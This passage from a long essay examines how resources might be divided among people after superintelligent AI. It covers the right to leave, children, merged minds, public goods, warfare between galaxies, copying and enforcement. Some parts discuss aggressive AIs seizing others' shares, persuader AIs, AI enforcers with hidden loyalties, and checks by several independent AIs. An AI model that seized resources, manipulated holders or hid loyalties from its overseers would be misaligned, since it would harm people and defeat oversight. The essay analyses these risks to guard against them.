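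Suppose also that living there is worth 1.5 units to each member as long as at least 600 people stay to keep everything running, and nothing if fewer do. If a member expects the others to stay, she stays too, because 1.5 is more than the 1 unit she would get by leaving. If she expects everyone else to leave, she leaves too, because staying would be worth nothing to her, while joining the queue gives her a 40% chance of getting 1 unit. If everyone leaves, the members get 400 units in total and lose a way of life that was worth 1,500 units to them. Banks can fail in the same way when depositors all want their money at once.

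Governments often prevent bank runs by insuring deposits. An enforcer could insure communities too, but it would have to use other holders' resources to do so, and communities would then have less reason to keep reserves. The enforcer could instead limit what people receive when they leave.

| What each leaver gets | If 100 leave | If 500 try to leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | All get it, and 300 units remain | 400 get it and 100 get nothing |
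| 0.4 units | All get it, and 360 units remain | All get it, and 200 units remain |
| 0.4 units now and 0.6 later | The community owes them 60 units | The community owes them 300 units |
| Nothing | The community keeps 400 units | The community keeps 400 units |

Paying everybody 0.4 units removes the reason to hurry. The community has 0.4 units for each remaining member however many have already left, so a member who hears a rumour can wait to see whether it is true. She might still leave if she thought the community was about to collapse, but a false rumour would do much less damage.

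Under this rule, each person who leaves would lose 0.6 units, which the community could pay them out of its income. If the dam earns 30 units a year, paying off 100 leavers would take two years and paying off 500 would take ten, provided that those who remain can still run it. If leavers get nothing, as in *Hofer*, there is never a rush to leave, but few people can afford to go, and the elders know this.

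A better rule might require everyone to keep a small part of their share outside any community, with no way to sign it away. Even a millionth of an equal share of the cosmic endowment could support 10^42 lives by Bostrom's estimate, and the community could use the rest for temples. This would protect leavers from poverty, though they might still think it unfair to lose nearly all they had put in. Hutterites would presumably object to personal reserves, since they reject personal ownership. But the enforcer could keep the same resources in a common fund for leavers, so no Hutterite would have to own anything while living in the colony.

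### People who can't choose

A reserve is useful only to someone who can decide to leave. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to babies if an AI acted on each individual's wishes separately. A six-month-old doesn't know that it is supposed to become an adult, since that goal comes only from its genes and its parents. If the AI worked out what the baby would want if it knew more and thought faster, it might turn the baby into a "super-infant" that never became a human adult. He supposed that some people might even want to give infants private universes as a matter of individual rights. He had the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, whose extrapolated wishes might not include what the rest of us would call a rescue.

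Yudkowsky thought this would be taking philosophy too far, but he wasn't certain, because a civilisation of the thirty-second century might be used to far stranger minds and see no reason to interfere. He wanted to avoid settling the matter by accident. An AI that served individual wishes alone would consider the baby's parents only if the baby's extrapolated wishes did, so its programmers would have decided a deep moral question merely by choosing that design.

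He had once been the kind of libertarian who would forbid even the smallest unwanted touch. By 2004 he thought that people affecting each other without consent was a basic part of human life, and that removing it would also remove much that is good in human nature. Children, for example, don't consent to the language or manners their parents teach them.

Yudkowsky raised the possibility of requiring immature minds to grow up before they choose. A six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old and could then decide where to go from there. This seems right for ordinary children, and it is compatible with individual shares if somebody looks after the child's share until then.

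If the community holds a child's share, its leaders may spend it before the child is old enough to object. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 members who pooled their units are children. If the community must keep the children's units intact, it can spend at most 700, and after the dam, the school and the temple it has only 100 left for adults who leave. This would protect children much better, but adults would have less to spend together and more reason to fear leaving too late to get their share.

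Waiting doesn't help people who won't recover. Suppose a woman gives her share to a convent at forty, develops Alzheimer's disease at eighty, and now asks every morning to go home. Before she became ill, she might have insisted that she stay, and she may not understand what she is now asking for. Reasonable people would disagree about which wish should count, but at least the convent shouldn't decide, since it keeps her share if she stays.

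### Shared worlds and merged minds

Yampolskiy would allow people who share a simulated universe to "divorce". This should be easier than leaving a Hutterite colony, because a simulated temple is data, so each person can keep a complete copy and they only have to split the computing power. Nobody would have to stay because of what they had spent on the building.

People are much harder to divide than resources, so separation is painless only for those who cared mainly about their physical surroundings. If Ada, Ben and Carla share a world and Ada moves out, Ben can't go on living with both Ada and Carla unless he travels back and forth or lets the AI make a copy of him. If two parents divorce, their child can't simply keep both homes as they were.

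Other people might join together so closely that leaving hardly makes sense. A participant in the 2010 exchange about equal division expected most people in the future to be parts of larger people, which would make it difficult to give each person a share. Another replied that the AI would divide the universe once, among the people alive at the time, so later mergers would cause no trouble unless people's identities had blurred before the division.

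Counting people only once settles the amounts. If ten people merge after the division, the new mind has ten shares. If the AI counted again every century and gave each mind one share, those ten people would lose nine of their shares by merging, while somebody who made nine copies of themselves would end up with ten. But a single count also fixes the definition of a person at that moment. Yudkowsky objected to individual wishes as a starting point partly for this reason. Under a collective process, extrapolated humanity could later decide to give chimpanzees a vote, whereas a programmer who hands out permanent individual rights has to define an individual correctly on the first attempt.

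Dividing the universe once also doesn't give anyone a way out of a merger of minds. A Hutterite who regrets his baptism still exists and can ask to leave, but after ten minds merge into one, there may be nobody left who could ask. Or part of the merged mind may want to leave but have no way to tell which memories are its own.

Before merging, each of the ten could store a copy of themselves, which the enforcer would wake from time to time and ask whether it still agreed to the merger. The copy would be judging a life it had never lived. If it refused, the merged mind could give it a tenth of its resources to live on separately. But the part of the merged mind that grew out of that person would remain in the merged mind.

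## Goods and harms that cannot be confined to one share

A monastery or a merged mind is hard to split up because its parts have grown together. Other things are hard to divide for simpler reasons. Once someone proves a theorem, everybody can use it. There is only one Earth, and one person's friendship can't be allocated to someone else as part of a share. A weapon built in one share can also destroy another.

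### Knowledge and art

Suppose ten holders could all use a better engine. Each step towards it takes 1 unit of resources and is worth 0.3 to each holder, because anyone can copy the design. A step is therefore worth 3 to the group, but a holder who funds one alone gets back only 0.3, so nobody does. If all ten funded one step each, every holder would spend 1 and get 3.

Dividing the resources causes this problem. Suppose the ten together own 3,000 units and each step raises output by a thousandth. Someone who owned all 3,000 would gain 3 from a step and gladly fund it, but someone who owns 300 gains only 0.3.

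The problem shrinks as shares grow. A holder with 2,000 units would gain 2 from a step, so it would be worth funding even if nobody else helped, though she might wait in the hope that somebody else would fund it first. Shares of the cosmic endowment would be so large that most people could probably have all the science and art they wanted for their own use. Projects too big for one share would still be underfunded, as would things people value but wouldn't fund alone, like the common cause that the million galaxy owners neglected.

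The ten could sign a contract to pay 0.1 each per step, valid only if everyone signs. Each would gain 0.2, and anyone who refused would lose that gain. This works if they all know that everyone benefits. But Ben may claim that the engine is useless to him and tell the others to go ahead without him. The other nine would then pay 0.11 each and still gain, so they probably would. If all ten made the same claim, nobody would build the engine.

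An enforcer could tax everyone 0.1 instead. But if only four of the ten can use the engine, those four gain 0.2 each and the other six lose 0.1 each. The total gain is still positive, but the six could fairly complain that they agreed to divide resources to keep others from spending their shares on things that don't benefit them.

Patents would avoid the tax. Ada could pay for a step and charge the other nine 0.2 each to use it, taking in 1.8. But a holder who valued the step at only 0.1 would go without it, even though letting her use it would cost nothing. The enforcer would also have to find out whether Carla copied the engine or invented it herself, which would be hard if every holder had an AI capable of inventing it.

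### Sorting people by what they want to share

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that people have a reason to understate how much they want goods like these. The economist Charles Tiebout replied in 1956 that the problem is smaller for goods that only the residents of one place can use, such as a beach or a school. If many towns offer different services at different taxes, people will move to the town that suits them, and their moves will show what they want.

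This resembles Nozick's framework, but Tiebout stated his assumptions more precisely. An AI-run division would satisfy some of them much better than any real country does.

| Tiebout's assumption | In an AI-run division |
| --- | --- |
| People can move freely | Holds between simulated worlds, hardly at all between galaxies |
| People know what each community offers | Holds if communities let an AI tell their members |
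| There are many communities | Space for them is plentiful, but like-minded neighbours may not be |
| Jobs don't tie anyone down, because everyone lives on dividends | Holds if people can live on their shares |
| One community's services don't help or harm another | Fails for knowledge, weapons and persuasion |
| Each set of services has a best community size, at which it costs least per resident | Holds for beaches, fails for theorems |
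| Communities below that size seek new residents, and those above it do the opposite | Depends on each community's rules |

The cost per person of a theorem keeps falling as more people use it, so the best community for sharing it is everyone.

In 1981, the economist Truman Bewley criticised Tiebout's theory with examples in which the way people sort themselves into communities is wasteful, or they never settle. He could prove Tiebout's conclusion only by making strong assumptions under which public goods behave much like private ones, such as the cost of a service rising in proportion to the number of residents.

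Sorting can go wrong without that assumption. Suppose ten astronomers live in a town with an observatory and ten musicians live in another with a concert hall. Each building costs 100 units, however many people use it, so everyone pays 10. People value their favourite building at 30 and the other at 10, so each gains 20. If all twenty lived together and shared both buildings, each would still pay 10 but would gain 30. Yet an astronomer who moved to the musicians' town alone would pay about 9 for a hall she values at 10. So nobody moves, even though everyone would be better off living together.

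An AI could suggest that everyone move at once, or let people visit both buildings remotely so that nobody had to move. That would solve the problem, but people's moves would no longer reveal what they want. The AI would have to ask them, and Ben would again have a reason to lie.

### Things there is only one of

An AI that could place individual atoms could build every holder a Venice physically indistinguishable from the original. That would satisfy people who like canals, but not someone who wants the original because their ancestors built it.

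Earth has the same problem on a larger scale. Dividing its land equally among eight billion people would give each person a little under two hectares, counting Antarctica and the Sahara, but hardly anyone would value a hectare of ice as much as a hectare of Jerusalem.

People could take turns. If Venice admitted 100,000 visitors a day, each of eight billion people would get a day there about every 220 years. That is too long a wait for people alive today, but it might be reasonable for people who expect to live for millions of years. Taking turns wouldn't help people who want to live in Venice, though, or who disagree about whether to restore it. Six Christian denominations share the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, and none of them may rearrange the common parts without the others' agreement. A wooden ladder has stood under one of its windows since the eighteenth century, apart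 from a few brief removals, because they have never agreed to take it away.

Dworkin's auction would give a unique thing to whoever would give up the most for it, and the other bidders would get more of everything else. This is a good way to decide who gets a house with a view. But some believers would not accept any number of galaxies in exchange for a holy site. Since everyone has the same number of clamshells to bid with, these believers couldn't outbid a larger religion whose members pooled theirs, and the biggest group would probably win.

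The night sky also cannot be confined to one share. Holders might want to surround their stars with machinery to collect the energy, and each star would then vanish from Earth's sky after a delay of one year per light-year of distance. About 9,000 stars are visible to the naked eye, roughly one in ten million of those in our galaxy, so sparing them would mean giving up very little energy. Sparing the band of the Milky Way would mean giving up far more, since its glow comes from billions of stars. In either case, the owners would have to give up some control over their shares for the sake of people who like the view.

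### Company and admiration

Suppose Ada wants Ben to live with her in the forest, while Ben would like to see her for lunch on Sundays. Either can refuse the other's plan, so they will probably settle on lunch. Ada could offer Ben part of her share to move in, but she wants him to want to live there, and paying him might spoil that. A larger share would not help her, because Ben's desire to live with her is not one of the resources being divided.

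Even when people only want to pair off, there may be no arrangement that lasts. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley gave an example about roommates in 1962 that also applies to people sharing worlds. Ada would most like to live with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ada, and all three would rather live with anyone than with Dan. There are two worlds with room for two people each, so somebody must live with Dan. Suppose Ada does, and Ben and Carla live together. Carla prefers Ada to Ben, and Ada prefers anyone to Dan, so Ada and Carla move in together. Ben is now with Dan, and Ada leaves Carla for him, which puts Carla with Dan. Ben then leaves Ada for Carla, and Ada is with Dan again. This cycle depends on people having the right to leave, but without that right somebody would have to live with a person they wanted to leave.

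Rank is also scarce, because there can be only one best chess player however many galaxies there are to share. In 1976, the economist Fred Hirsch described such things as *positional goods*, whose value to one person depends on how many others have them. Division can create more first places. If eight billion people lived in communities of 100, there would be 80 million local champions. That would satisfy someone who wants to be admired by their neighbours, but someone who wants to be the best player who ever lived would still be competing with everyone.

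Fame is limited by people's attention. If each person can keep track of 5,000 others, the average person is known to 5,000 people, and greater wealth won't change that. Holders could increase the total by improving their memories or creating new minds to admire them, so many people might be tempted by something like Dan's thousand cheerful servants.

### One aggressor among many

In the cases so far, the worst that can happen is that people miss out on something. Weapons are more serious, because one holder's choice could leave the others with nothing.

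Yudkowsky made this argument in 2001 as part of his case for a single Sysop. He imagined that each new AI founds its own polis as it becomes more intelligent than humans, so that everyone can live under the definition of friendliness they prefer. Most of these AIs are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. But if new AIs keep being created, he argued, one will eventually be evil and aggressive, and it will swallow everyone in the Solar System who isn't already protected by an earlier superintelligence.

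An AI that serves one share loyally, even without malice, is a danger to the other shares unless it also respects their boundaries. *The Friendly AI Game*, an online discussion, began with a suggestion that an AI might be safe if it cared about only one small area. Somebody pointed out that such an AI would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area.

The argument about probability is sound if the AIs are independent. If developers copied one design everywhere, the AIs would probably all be peaceful or all be aggressive, and adding more of them would add little risk. The amount of damage depends almost entirely on whether attack beats defence. Suppose there are 10,000 independent AIs and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an aggressor, so that we should expect about ten aggressors. If any one of them can destroy everybody, the chance that everybody survives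 is about 1 in 22,000. If each can seize only one neighbouring share before the others stop it, about ten of the 10,000 shares are lost.

With equal shares, an aggressor starts with an eight-billionth of all resources, so the other holders combined have far more. But this advantage matters only if they act together. An aggressor that kept doubling its resources by conquering rivals of its own size would own everything after 33 victories. The others have to intervene early, and the farther apart they live, the later they will hear of an attack.

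Some weapons might not require conquest. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists threats that could end a civilisation spread across a galaxy, including self-replicating machines that hunt for life and *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Stone guesses that vacuum decay has a 50% chance of being possible. He argues that with enough independent star systems and enough time, somebody will almost certainly set off one of these disasters, perhaps deliberately, to end widespread suffering.

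A small chance of disaster each century becomes almost certain disaster only if the chance stays above some minimum. If it is 1% in the first century and halves every century after, the total never exceeds 2%. Stone allows that our descendants might become wise enough to bring the risk to zero. According to a comment beneath *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, most of the listed disasters either have defences or rest on doubtful physics. Vacuum decay is the hardest to dismiss, because no shield would stop it.

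If such a weapon is possible, keeping it out of everyone's hands would take an enforcer that Stone likens to God. He thinks it would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, be impossible to overthrow or evade, know every route to disaster, watch for all of them, and be able to stop anyone. It would also have to deal with any aliens it met.

### Whether distant shares could defend themselves

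In a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin explains an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, about the distance to Andromeda. Millidge assumes known physics and two equally advanced civilisations, each using the resources of a whole galaxy. Under these assumptions, only three weapons seem feasible.

An attacker could combine lasers from many stars into a 10^35-watt beam, enough to blow Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. The beam would arrive without warning, but by then the information used to aim it would be five million years old. The attacker could easily predict the positions of stars and planets over that time, but not those of habitats that change course at random.

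The attacker could also fire projectiles at close to the speed of light that can steer towards moving targets, but the defender would see them coming and would only have to push them slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down for thousands of years with its exhaust pointing at the defender, which would make a surprise attack difficult. Wiblin concludes that a conqueror would probably use more resources than it could gain, provided the defender had scattered its people and machines in advance.

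This argument depends mostly on distance. The table is for a projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light and a habitat that has moved off its expected course at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace.

| Distance between attacker and defender | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | How far the habitat has strayed | Longest warning of the projectile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
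| 4 light-hours (Sun to Neptune) | 8 hours | 29 kilometres | 27 minutes |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 63 million kilometres | 110 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 160 billion kilometres | 280,000 years |

Owners of separate galaxies could probably defend themselves, but owners of separate asteroids in the Solar System probably couldn't. This favours some division of distant space, but it doesn't help in the early years, when everyone still lives close together.

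An anonymous critique called *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* objects that light spreads out too much for the lasers to work as described. The spreading is certainly a problem, because hitting a spot 300 kilometres wide in Andromeda with infrared light would require a mirror roughly 100 million kilometres across, or many smaller ones acting as one that size. But this makes the attack harder, which strengthens the conclusion. A better objection is that the two sides may not be equal. An owner that had bought up a thousand galaxies could sustain a very wasteful war against an owner with one.

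Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, reaches the opposite conclusion about conflict between states. He argues that war in space favours whoever attacks first and keeps the initiative, though he thinks deterrence and arms control could still prevent such a war. The two analyses don't really conflict, because states today are much closer together than galaxies are.

Scholars also disagree about whether settlers would want to fight. In Nautilus, Torres used evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that spreading through space could make human extinction more likely. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture of universal conflict largely flawed. Neither side can test its predictions about people who don't exist yet, but the effects of distance follow from known physics.

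### Races for space that nobody owns

Holders could also harm one another without fighting, by racing for unclaimed resources. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes colonists who settle around a star, build new ships there and send them to farther stars. Colonists who stop to enjoy themselves fall behind, so after many generations only those who expand as fast as they can sustain remain at the frontier, whatever the original settlers wanted. These colonists may use up much of what they reach just to keep moving.

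A small difference in speed can decide who gets nearly everything. Suppose two groups set out from stars ten light-years apart, one at 98% of the speed of light and the other at 99%. The slower group arrives first only within a ball of space about 1,000 light-years across. The faster group gets everything beyond it, including almost all of our galaxy. Raising a ship's speed from 98% to 99% takes about 50% more energy, so both groups have a strong reason to burn more fuel. In the simplest model of such contests, where losers don't get their spending back, the racers together spend on average as much as the prize is worth.

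Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), a blog, discusses a race between "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with happy people, and "Locusts", who care only about expanding. It argues that spreading happiness is only slightly harder than just spreading, since the Eudaimonians can send out equally fast ships and build their happy worlds afterwards. This is a good argument if the Eudaimonians are patient and don't let the Locusts get ahead by even 1%.

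*Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. Crossing the Milky Way in steps of ten light-years takes about 10,000 generations. If people sent ships directly from the Solar System to distant galaxies, there would be only a few generations, and competition might produce quite different behaviour.

According to Hanson's summary, the result applies only where nobody can enforce property rights in newly reached places. Hanson (2008) later wrote that settlers' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate. The condition matters a great deal for dividing the universe, because people who each held a ticket to a particular galaxy would gain nothing by arriving somewhere else first, as long as settlers honoured each other's tickets. Ensuring that would take enforcement, such as a guard on every spacecraft, because a written promise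 would not be enough.

Anyone who refuses to join the division is a further problem. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a scenario with several superintelligent AIs, in which the friendly ones work for companies, police forces or governments that might have no interest in space. A hostile AI that expanded into space could eventually have far more resources than the friendly ones. Dividing space therefore has to begin before any outsider gets a long head start, even if the people who hold shares would rather wait.

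### Ideas that spread

A fence that stops every projectile would still let messages through. Suppose Dan has an AI write an argument so persuasive that most people who hear it give him their shares and repeat the argument to others. They all give up their shares voluntarily, so an enforcer that looked only at actions would find nothing wrong.

Like a disease, an idea of this kind keeps spreading if each convert persuades more than one other person on average, and dies out if each persuades fewer than one. So even an imperfect filter can stop it. If each convert would otherwise win five more, the idea dies out when holders' filters stop more than 80% of the messages. But the same filter would also stop a new religion, a great novel or a justified complaint about the enforcer, which spread from person to person too. Whoever sets the filter would have to decide what counts as manipulation, and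 a holder whose own AI does the filtering might never learn what it was keeping out.

Dangerous technology is an even harder problem, because its design is knowledge that can spread from one share to others. The contracts and taxes that would help people who hold shares pay for a better engine would also help them spread the design of a weapon.

### Living apart

Holders who wanted to avoid these harms could cut themselves off. Galaxies outside our own group will eventually drift beyond one another's reach, and their owners will then be safe from each other even if someone triggers vacuum decay. Until then, a holder could protect herself from dangerous ideas by refusing every message and visitor, but she would still need a defence against projectiles.

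By cutting herself off, she would also lose what others could give her. Suppose her share alone is worth 100 points to her, and new discoveries, music and friends from other shares add 20. Cutting herself off is worthwhile only if contact carries more than a 1 in 6 chance of losing all 120 points. Ada, who wants Ben's company, might value her friends at far more than 20 points, so the risk would have to be much greater to make cutting herself off worthwhile.

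Partial isolation might be better for most people. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language without trusting whoever sent it, so a cautious holder could accept proofs and refuse speeches. Music and advice can't be checked this way. She could also receive messages without replying and would still learn most of what others discover, but if everyone did this, nobody would send anything.

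Separate simulations could also keep people apart. Someone who lives inside a simulated world and can't affect anything outside it can't build a real weapon. Stone similarly suggests that people give up settling the galaxy, expand only in a digital world and use the physical one for resources. If the simulations run on machines close together, people could visit or message one another if both sides agreed, so they would lose much less by living apart than the owners of distant galaxies would. But they would all depend on the AI that runs the machines, as in Yampolskiy's proposal.

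Distance protects people without requiring them to trust an enforcer, because the speed of light limits who can reach them. But it also protects Dan, so anyone who wants to help the minds he keeps has to act before his galaxy is out of reach.

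## Decisions that still have to be made together

Before Ada can retreat to a galaxy of her own, other people have to accept that it belongs to her. They also have to accept the rule that gave it to her and the guard that keeps them out. Neither she nor anyone else can settle this alone, so every plan for dividing resources needs common answers to at least these questions:

| Decision | Main options |
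| --- | --- |
| Who receives a share | Everyone alive on a set date; future people; animals; AI systems |
| What counts as equal | Equal mass, equal energy, equal money in an auction, equal well-being |
| How to assign what nobody owns | First come, first served; present wealth; equal claims; common ownership |
| What newcomers get | An equal part of everything; a minimum from whoever made them; nothing |
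| Whether holders can lose a share | Free sale; swaps only; no transfers; confiscation as a penalty |
| Who enforces the rules | One AI; a copy on every spacecraft; several AIs that check each other; governments |
| When to divide | Now; in stages; after a long period of reflection |
| How to change the rules | Never; by unanimous consent; by a large majority; by letting them expire |

### Who receives a share

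Arbital counted everyone now alive mainly because this boundary is simple. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give a reason based on risk. Superintelligence might kill everybody, and a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares that danger with the people who build it. They conclude that fairness entitles her, and everyone else alive at the time, to some of the benefits if it goes well.

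Unlike simplicity, this explains what is wrong with leaving her out. But it is an argument for compensation, which needn't be equal. A girl of eight might lose 70 years of life and a man of 85 about six, so compensation in proportion to years lost would give her more than ten times as much as him. The argument may also cover animals and any AI systems that have interests, because a disaster could kill them too.

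Animals could have their own shares, spent by guardians, or only a claim on a common fund. Bostrom and colleagues suggest why even weak concern for animals might be enough to protect them. They imagine a planner who cares mostly about giving people cheap meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor society, she allows factory farming. As society gets richer, cheap meat matters less to her compared with the animals, and eventually she acts against factory farming. At very high levels of wealth, how much she cares about animals hardly matters, as long as she cares a little.

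They therefore recommend "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. A very small share of all resources would go to every value that needs few resources and that people oppose only because it uses them. By Bostrom's estimate, a millionth of the cosmic endowment could support 10^52 lives, so animals could benefit greatly. The policy wouldn't help P, who wanted no gambling halls anywhere, because the people who run them object to more than the resources a ban would take.

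Governments have hardly begun to decide how to divide the resources of space. Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos is space a private asset?* (2025) reports that no global body has clear authority over them, and that the Moon Agreement of 1979 never gained the support of the main space powers. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have set up systems for licensing the use of space resources. Unless governments agree on other rules, whoever arrives first will probably keep what they find.

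*If stars were given out today* works out another option, allocating stars in proportion to present wealth. A person would get one star in the Milky Way for every $4,500 they own, so Elon Musk would get about 100 million based on his fortune at the end of 2024. If the galaxy's 100 billion stars were instead shared equally among eight billion people, each would get 12 or 13. A person would need about $56,000 to get that many under the wealth rule, and most people own far less.

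Brookings Register supports neither, and calls for democratic stewardship of space as a shared realm. But if people own every star in common, they have to agree on what to do with each one, which again requires aggregating their values.

### Newcomers

People will keep having children after the division, and minds that run on computers could copy themselves in seconds. In a footnote to his 2001 sketch of the Sysop, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if the Solar System were divided again each time someone new appeared.

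Suppose one of six billion people makes six billion copies of himself. He and his copies are now just over half the population, so after the next division they control about half of everything, and everyone else has about half as much as before. Anybody who didn't make copies would lose out to those who did, so everyone would have to make copies too. Yudkowsky imagined humanity "cloning itself into abject poverty" within three seconds, as the copies experience time.

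His solution was to divide the matter once, among the people alive at the time, and then only track who owns what. Anyone who wanted to create a new person would first have to give them a Minimum Living Space. This might be enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories until the universe ends, or until mining probes return from Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system.

Suppose a share is 10^15 times the minimum. Its holder can double in number about 50 times, since 2^50 is roughly 10^15, and then has to stop. If each doubling takes a second, the holder reaches that limit in less than a minute. The share is then split among a quadrillion people with the bare minimum each, but nobody outside it has lost anything.

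| Rule | What the copier and six billion copies hold together | What everyone else keeps | What each copy gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide everything again per head | About half of everything | Half of their old share | As much as anyone else |
| The maker gives each copy the minimum | One original share | Their whole share | One minimum |
| The maker splits the share equally | One original share | Their whole share | About 170,000 minimums |

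The second rule protects the other holders but disadvantages the newcomers. A copy with one minimum lives alongside people who have 10^15 times as much, only because of who made it. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to a permanent underclass even if its members are rich by the standards of 2026, and this rule could create such an underclass within a minute.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar rule, under which anyone who creates a mind must first set aside enough to give it an adequate life without further help. They point out that today's child support, in which the state steps in when parents can't pay, would collapse if parents could make any number of children. They would allow some "free" births while the economy grows, provided the population doesn't grow faster. Such growth can't last long, because at 1% a year, eight billion people would become 10^58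 in about 11,000 years, less time than a spacecraft needs to cross the Milky Way.

The size of the minimum Living Space affects everyone, but the people it matters to most can't vote on it because they don't exist yet. Holders who want many descendants have a reason to set it low. The minimum also has to be impossible to give away. Otherwise Dan could create a thousand servants who would gladly hand their Living Space back to him immediately.

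The rule also makes the question of selling shares more serious. If Ada sold all her share except one minimum, she couldn't have a child, because she would have nothing to give it. A free market in shares would also be a market in the right to have children.

### Selling shares and checking the enforcer

People who favour free sale rely on the seller's consent. Bostrom and colleagues worry about a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. With such a system around, Ada's signature on a contract would be weak evidence that the contract was good for her. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the deal. This seems sensible, but somebody has to choose the guardian. If holders choose their own, a persuader could talk them into a bad one. If the enforcer supplies them all, it would have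 influence over every sale.

The enforcer needs checks too, because whoever secretly controlled the enforcer of every boundary in space would have far more power than the ruler of any country. Forethought describes how AI could help a small group seize a country. The builders could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, or give them loyalties that nobody can detect. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, having more than one branch of government oversee it, and limiting what even senior executives can do with the systems.

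Three enforcers from separate builders could watch each other and act only when at least two agree. If each has an independent 1% chance of a secret loyalty, the chance that at least two do is about 0.03%. The chances wouldn't be independent if the builders copied one another's methods, or if one government pressured all three. The enforcers would also decide by majority vote, but only on yes-or-no questions, which can't produce a cycle like the one in the valley.

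People could also check the design before switching it on, the job Yudkowsky gave his Last Judge. He was uncomfortable with the idea because it lets people from the past veto the future. An American from 1800 might be horrified by the year 2000, and Yudkowsky thought that even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from our own time might veto something equally harmless.

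He would let the programmers stop the AI, but not adjust it until they liked the answer. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A division would be especially hard to judge, because eight billion separate futures would almost certainly include something that any judge would find revolting.

### When to divide

*The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* argues against letting anyone take over space soon. People in the past made terrible moral mistakes, so whoever does so first will probably make some too, and getting even one important moral question wrong could lose nearly all the possible value. The paper recommends a long reflection, in which superintelligent AI philosophers work on ethics for a long time before anyone takes over space.

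This argument is stronger against a single plan for the universe than against division. Suppose each person has a one in a million chance of getting every important question right. A plan that depends on one person will almost certainly fail. If resources are divided equally among eight billion people, about 8,000 of them will succeed. They will hold only a millionth of the resources, so the result is no better on average, but others may see their choices and copy them. Waiting would be more valuable if people couldn't learn from each other, for instance because they lived too far apart.

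Caleb, a philosopher, argues in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) that nobody should start an effectively irreversible process of settling space until people have demonstrated robust ways to limit the suffering it could cause. His examples include sending microbes to seed life around other stars and founding colonies that could expand further. A division that gave Dan a galaxy before anyone could inspect what he did there would not meet this condition.

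Waiting reduces the available resources very little. We can reach things up to 16.6 billion light-years away, and each year of delay brings that limit about one light-year closer. The reachable region shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion each year, or roughly one and a half of the eight billion equal shares. After a thousand years of reflection, each holder would have lost about two ten-millionths of what they could have had.

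The loss to people could be much greater. About 60 million people die each year, and they would get nothing if the shares went to whoever is alive when the reflection ends. Listing the recipients now and distributing the galaxies later would fix this for anyone whose heirs could inherit a claim. The reflection concerns distant galaxies, so nobody would have to wait for medicine.

Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to agree early on some form of sharing. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, or where, and most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives. A promise to share therefore works like insurance for nearly everyone now, but whoever wins will no longer need it.

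It therefore seems best to agree on the principle while the winner is still unknown and to assign particular galaxies much later. Forethought suggests agreements that take effect only if AI starts to improve AI very quickly (an intelligence explosion) or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. It also suggests that new treaties could require international agreement for any claim beyond the Solar System, and it expects little resistance to such a clause. But governments may sign readily because the promise requires nothing of them today, and they could easily break it once keeping it means giving up a galaxy.

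*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space among the matters that need new laws and institutions. The rights have to be settled first, because a division made before anyone decides whether AI systems can hold shares would leave them out by default.

### Why Yudkowsky wouldn't start with individual shares

In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky asked why an AI shouldn't give each person their own wish. That would avoid the risk of an extrapolated majority becoming a tyranny, and anyone who wanted to follow the majority could still choose to. He answered that this might be a good place to end up but couldn't be the starting point.

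An AI that serves each person separately needs rules about where one person's wishes stop and another's begin, and about how those wishes interact. People who decide together can later replace these rules, but if each person decides only for themselves, nobody can, so any mistake the programmers made, such as a wrong definition of an individual, is permanent. He called this a "one-way hatch" because a group can choose to separate, but separate individuals have no way to choose to reunite.

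Yudkowsky also asked readers whether they were sure they didn't want a tyranny of the 95% majority. For example, nearly everyone might want to stop an AI from turning babies into "super-infants", and an individual design wouldn't let them.

He admitted that he might be wrong. The majority might fear majorities so much that it would forbid even the smallest unwanted touch, and then people would get individual shares anyway. Or he might discover, after throwing away the one chance to free humanity, that his own philosophy led to pure libertarianism. He was prepared to accept that, because it was better than everyone being dead.

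A reader, Christian Rovner, was uneasy that 80% of humanity might vote to shut out the other 20%. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner was thinking of an inalienable right, which holds whatever anybody thinks of it. But an AI can find such rights only in people's minds. If most people don't recognize the right even after their wishes are extrapolated, they may override it.

Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner said it should have power only over that minority. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was again an individual design. When Rovner said he didn't impose his libertarianism on other people, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose it on humankind.

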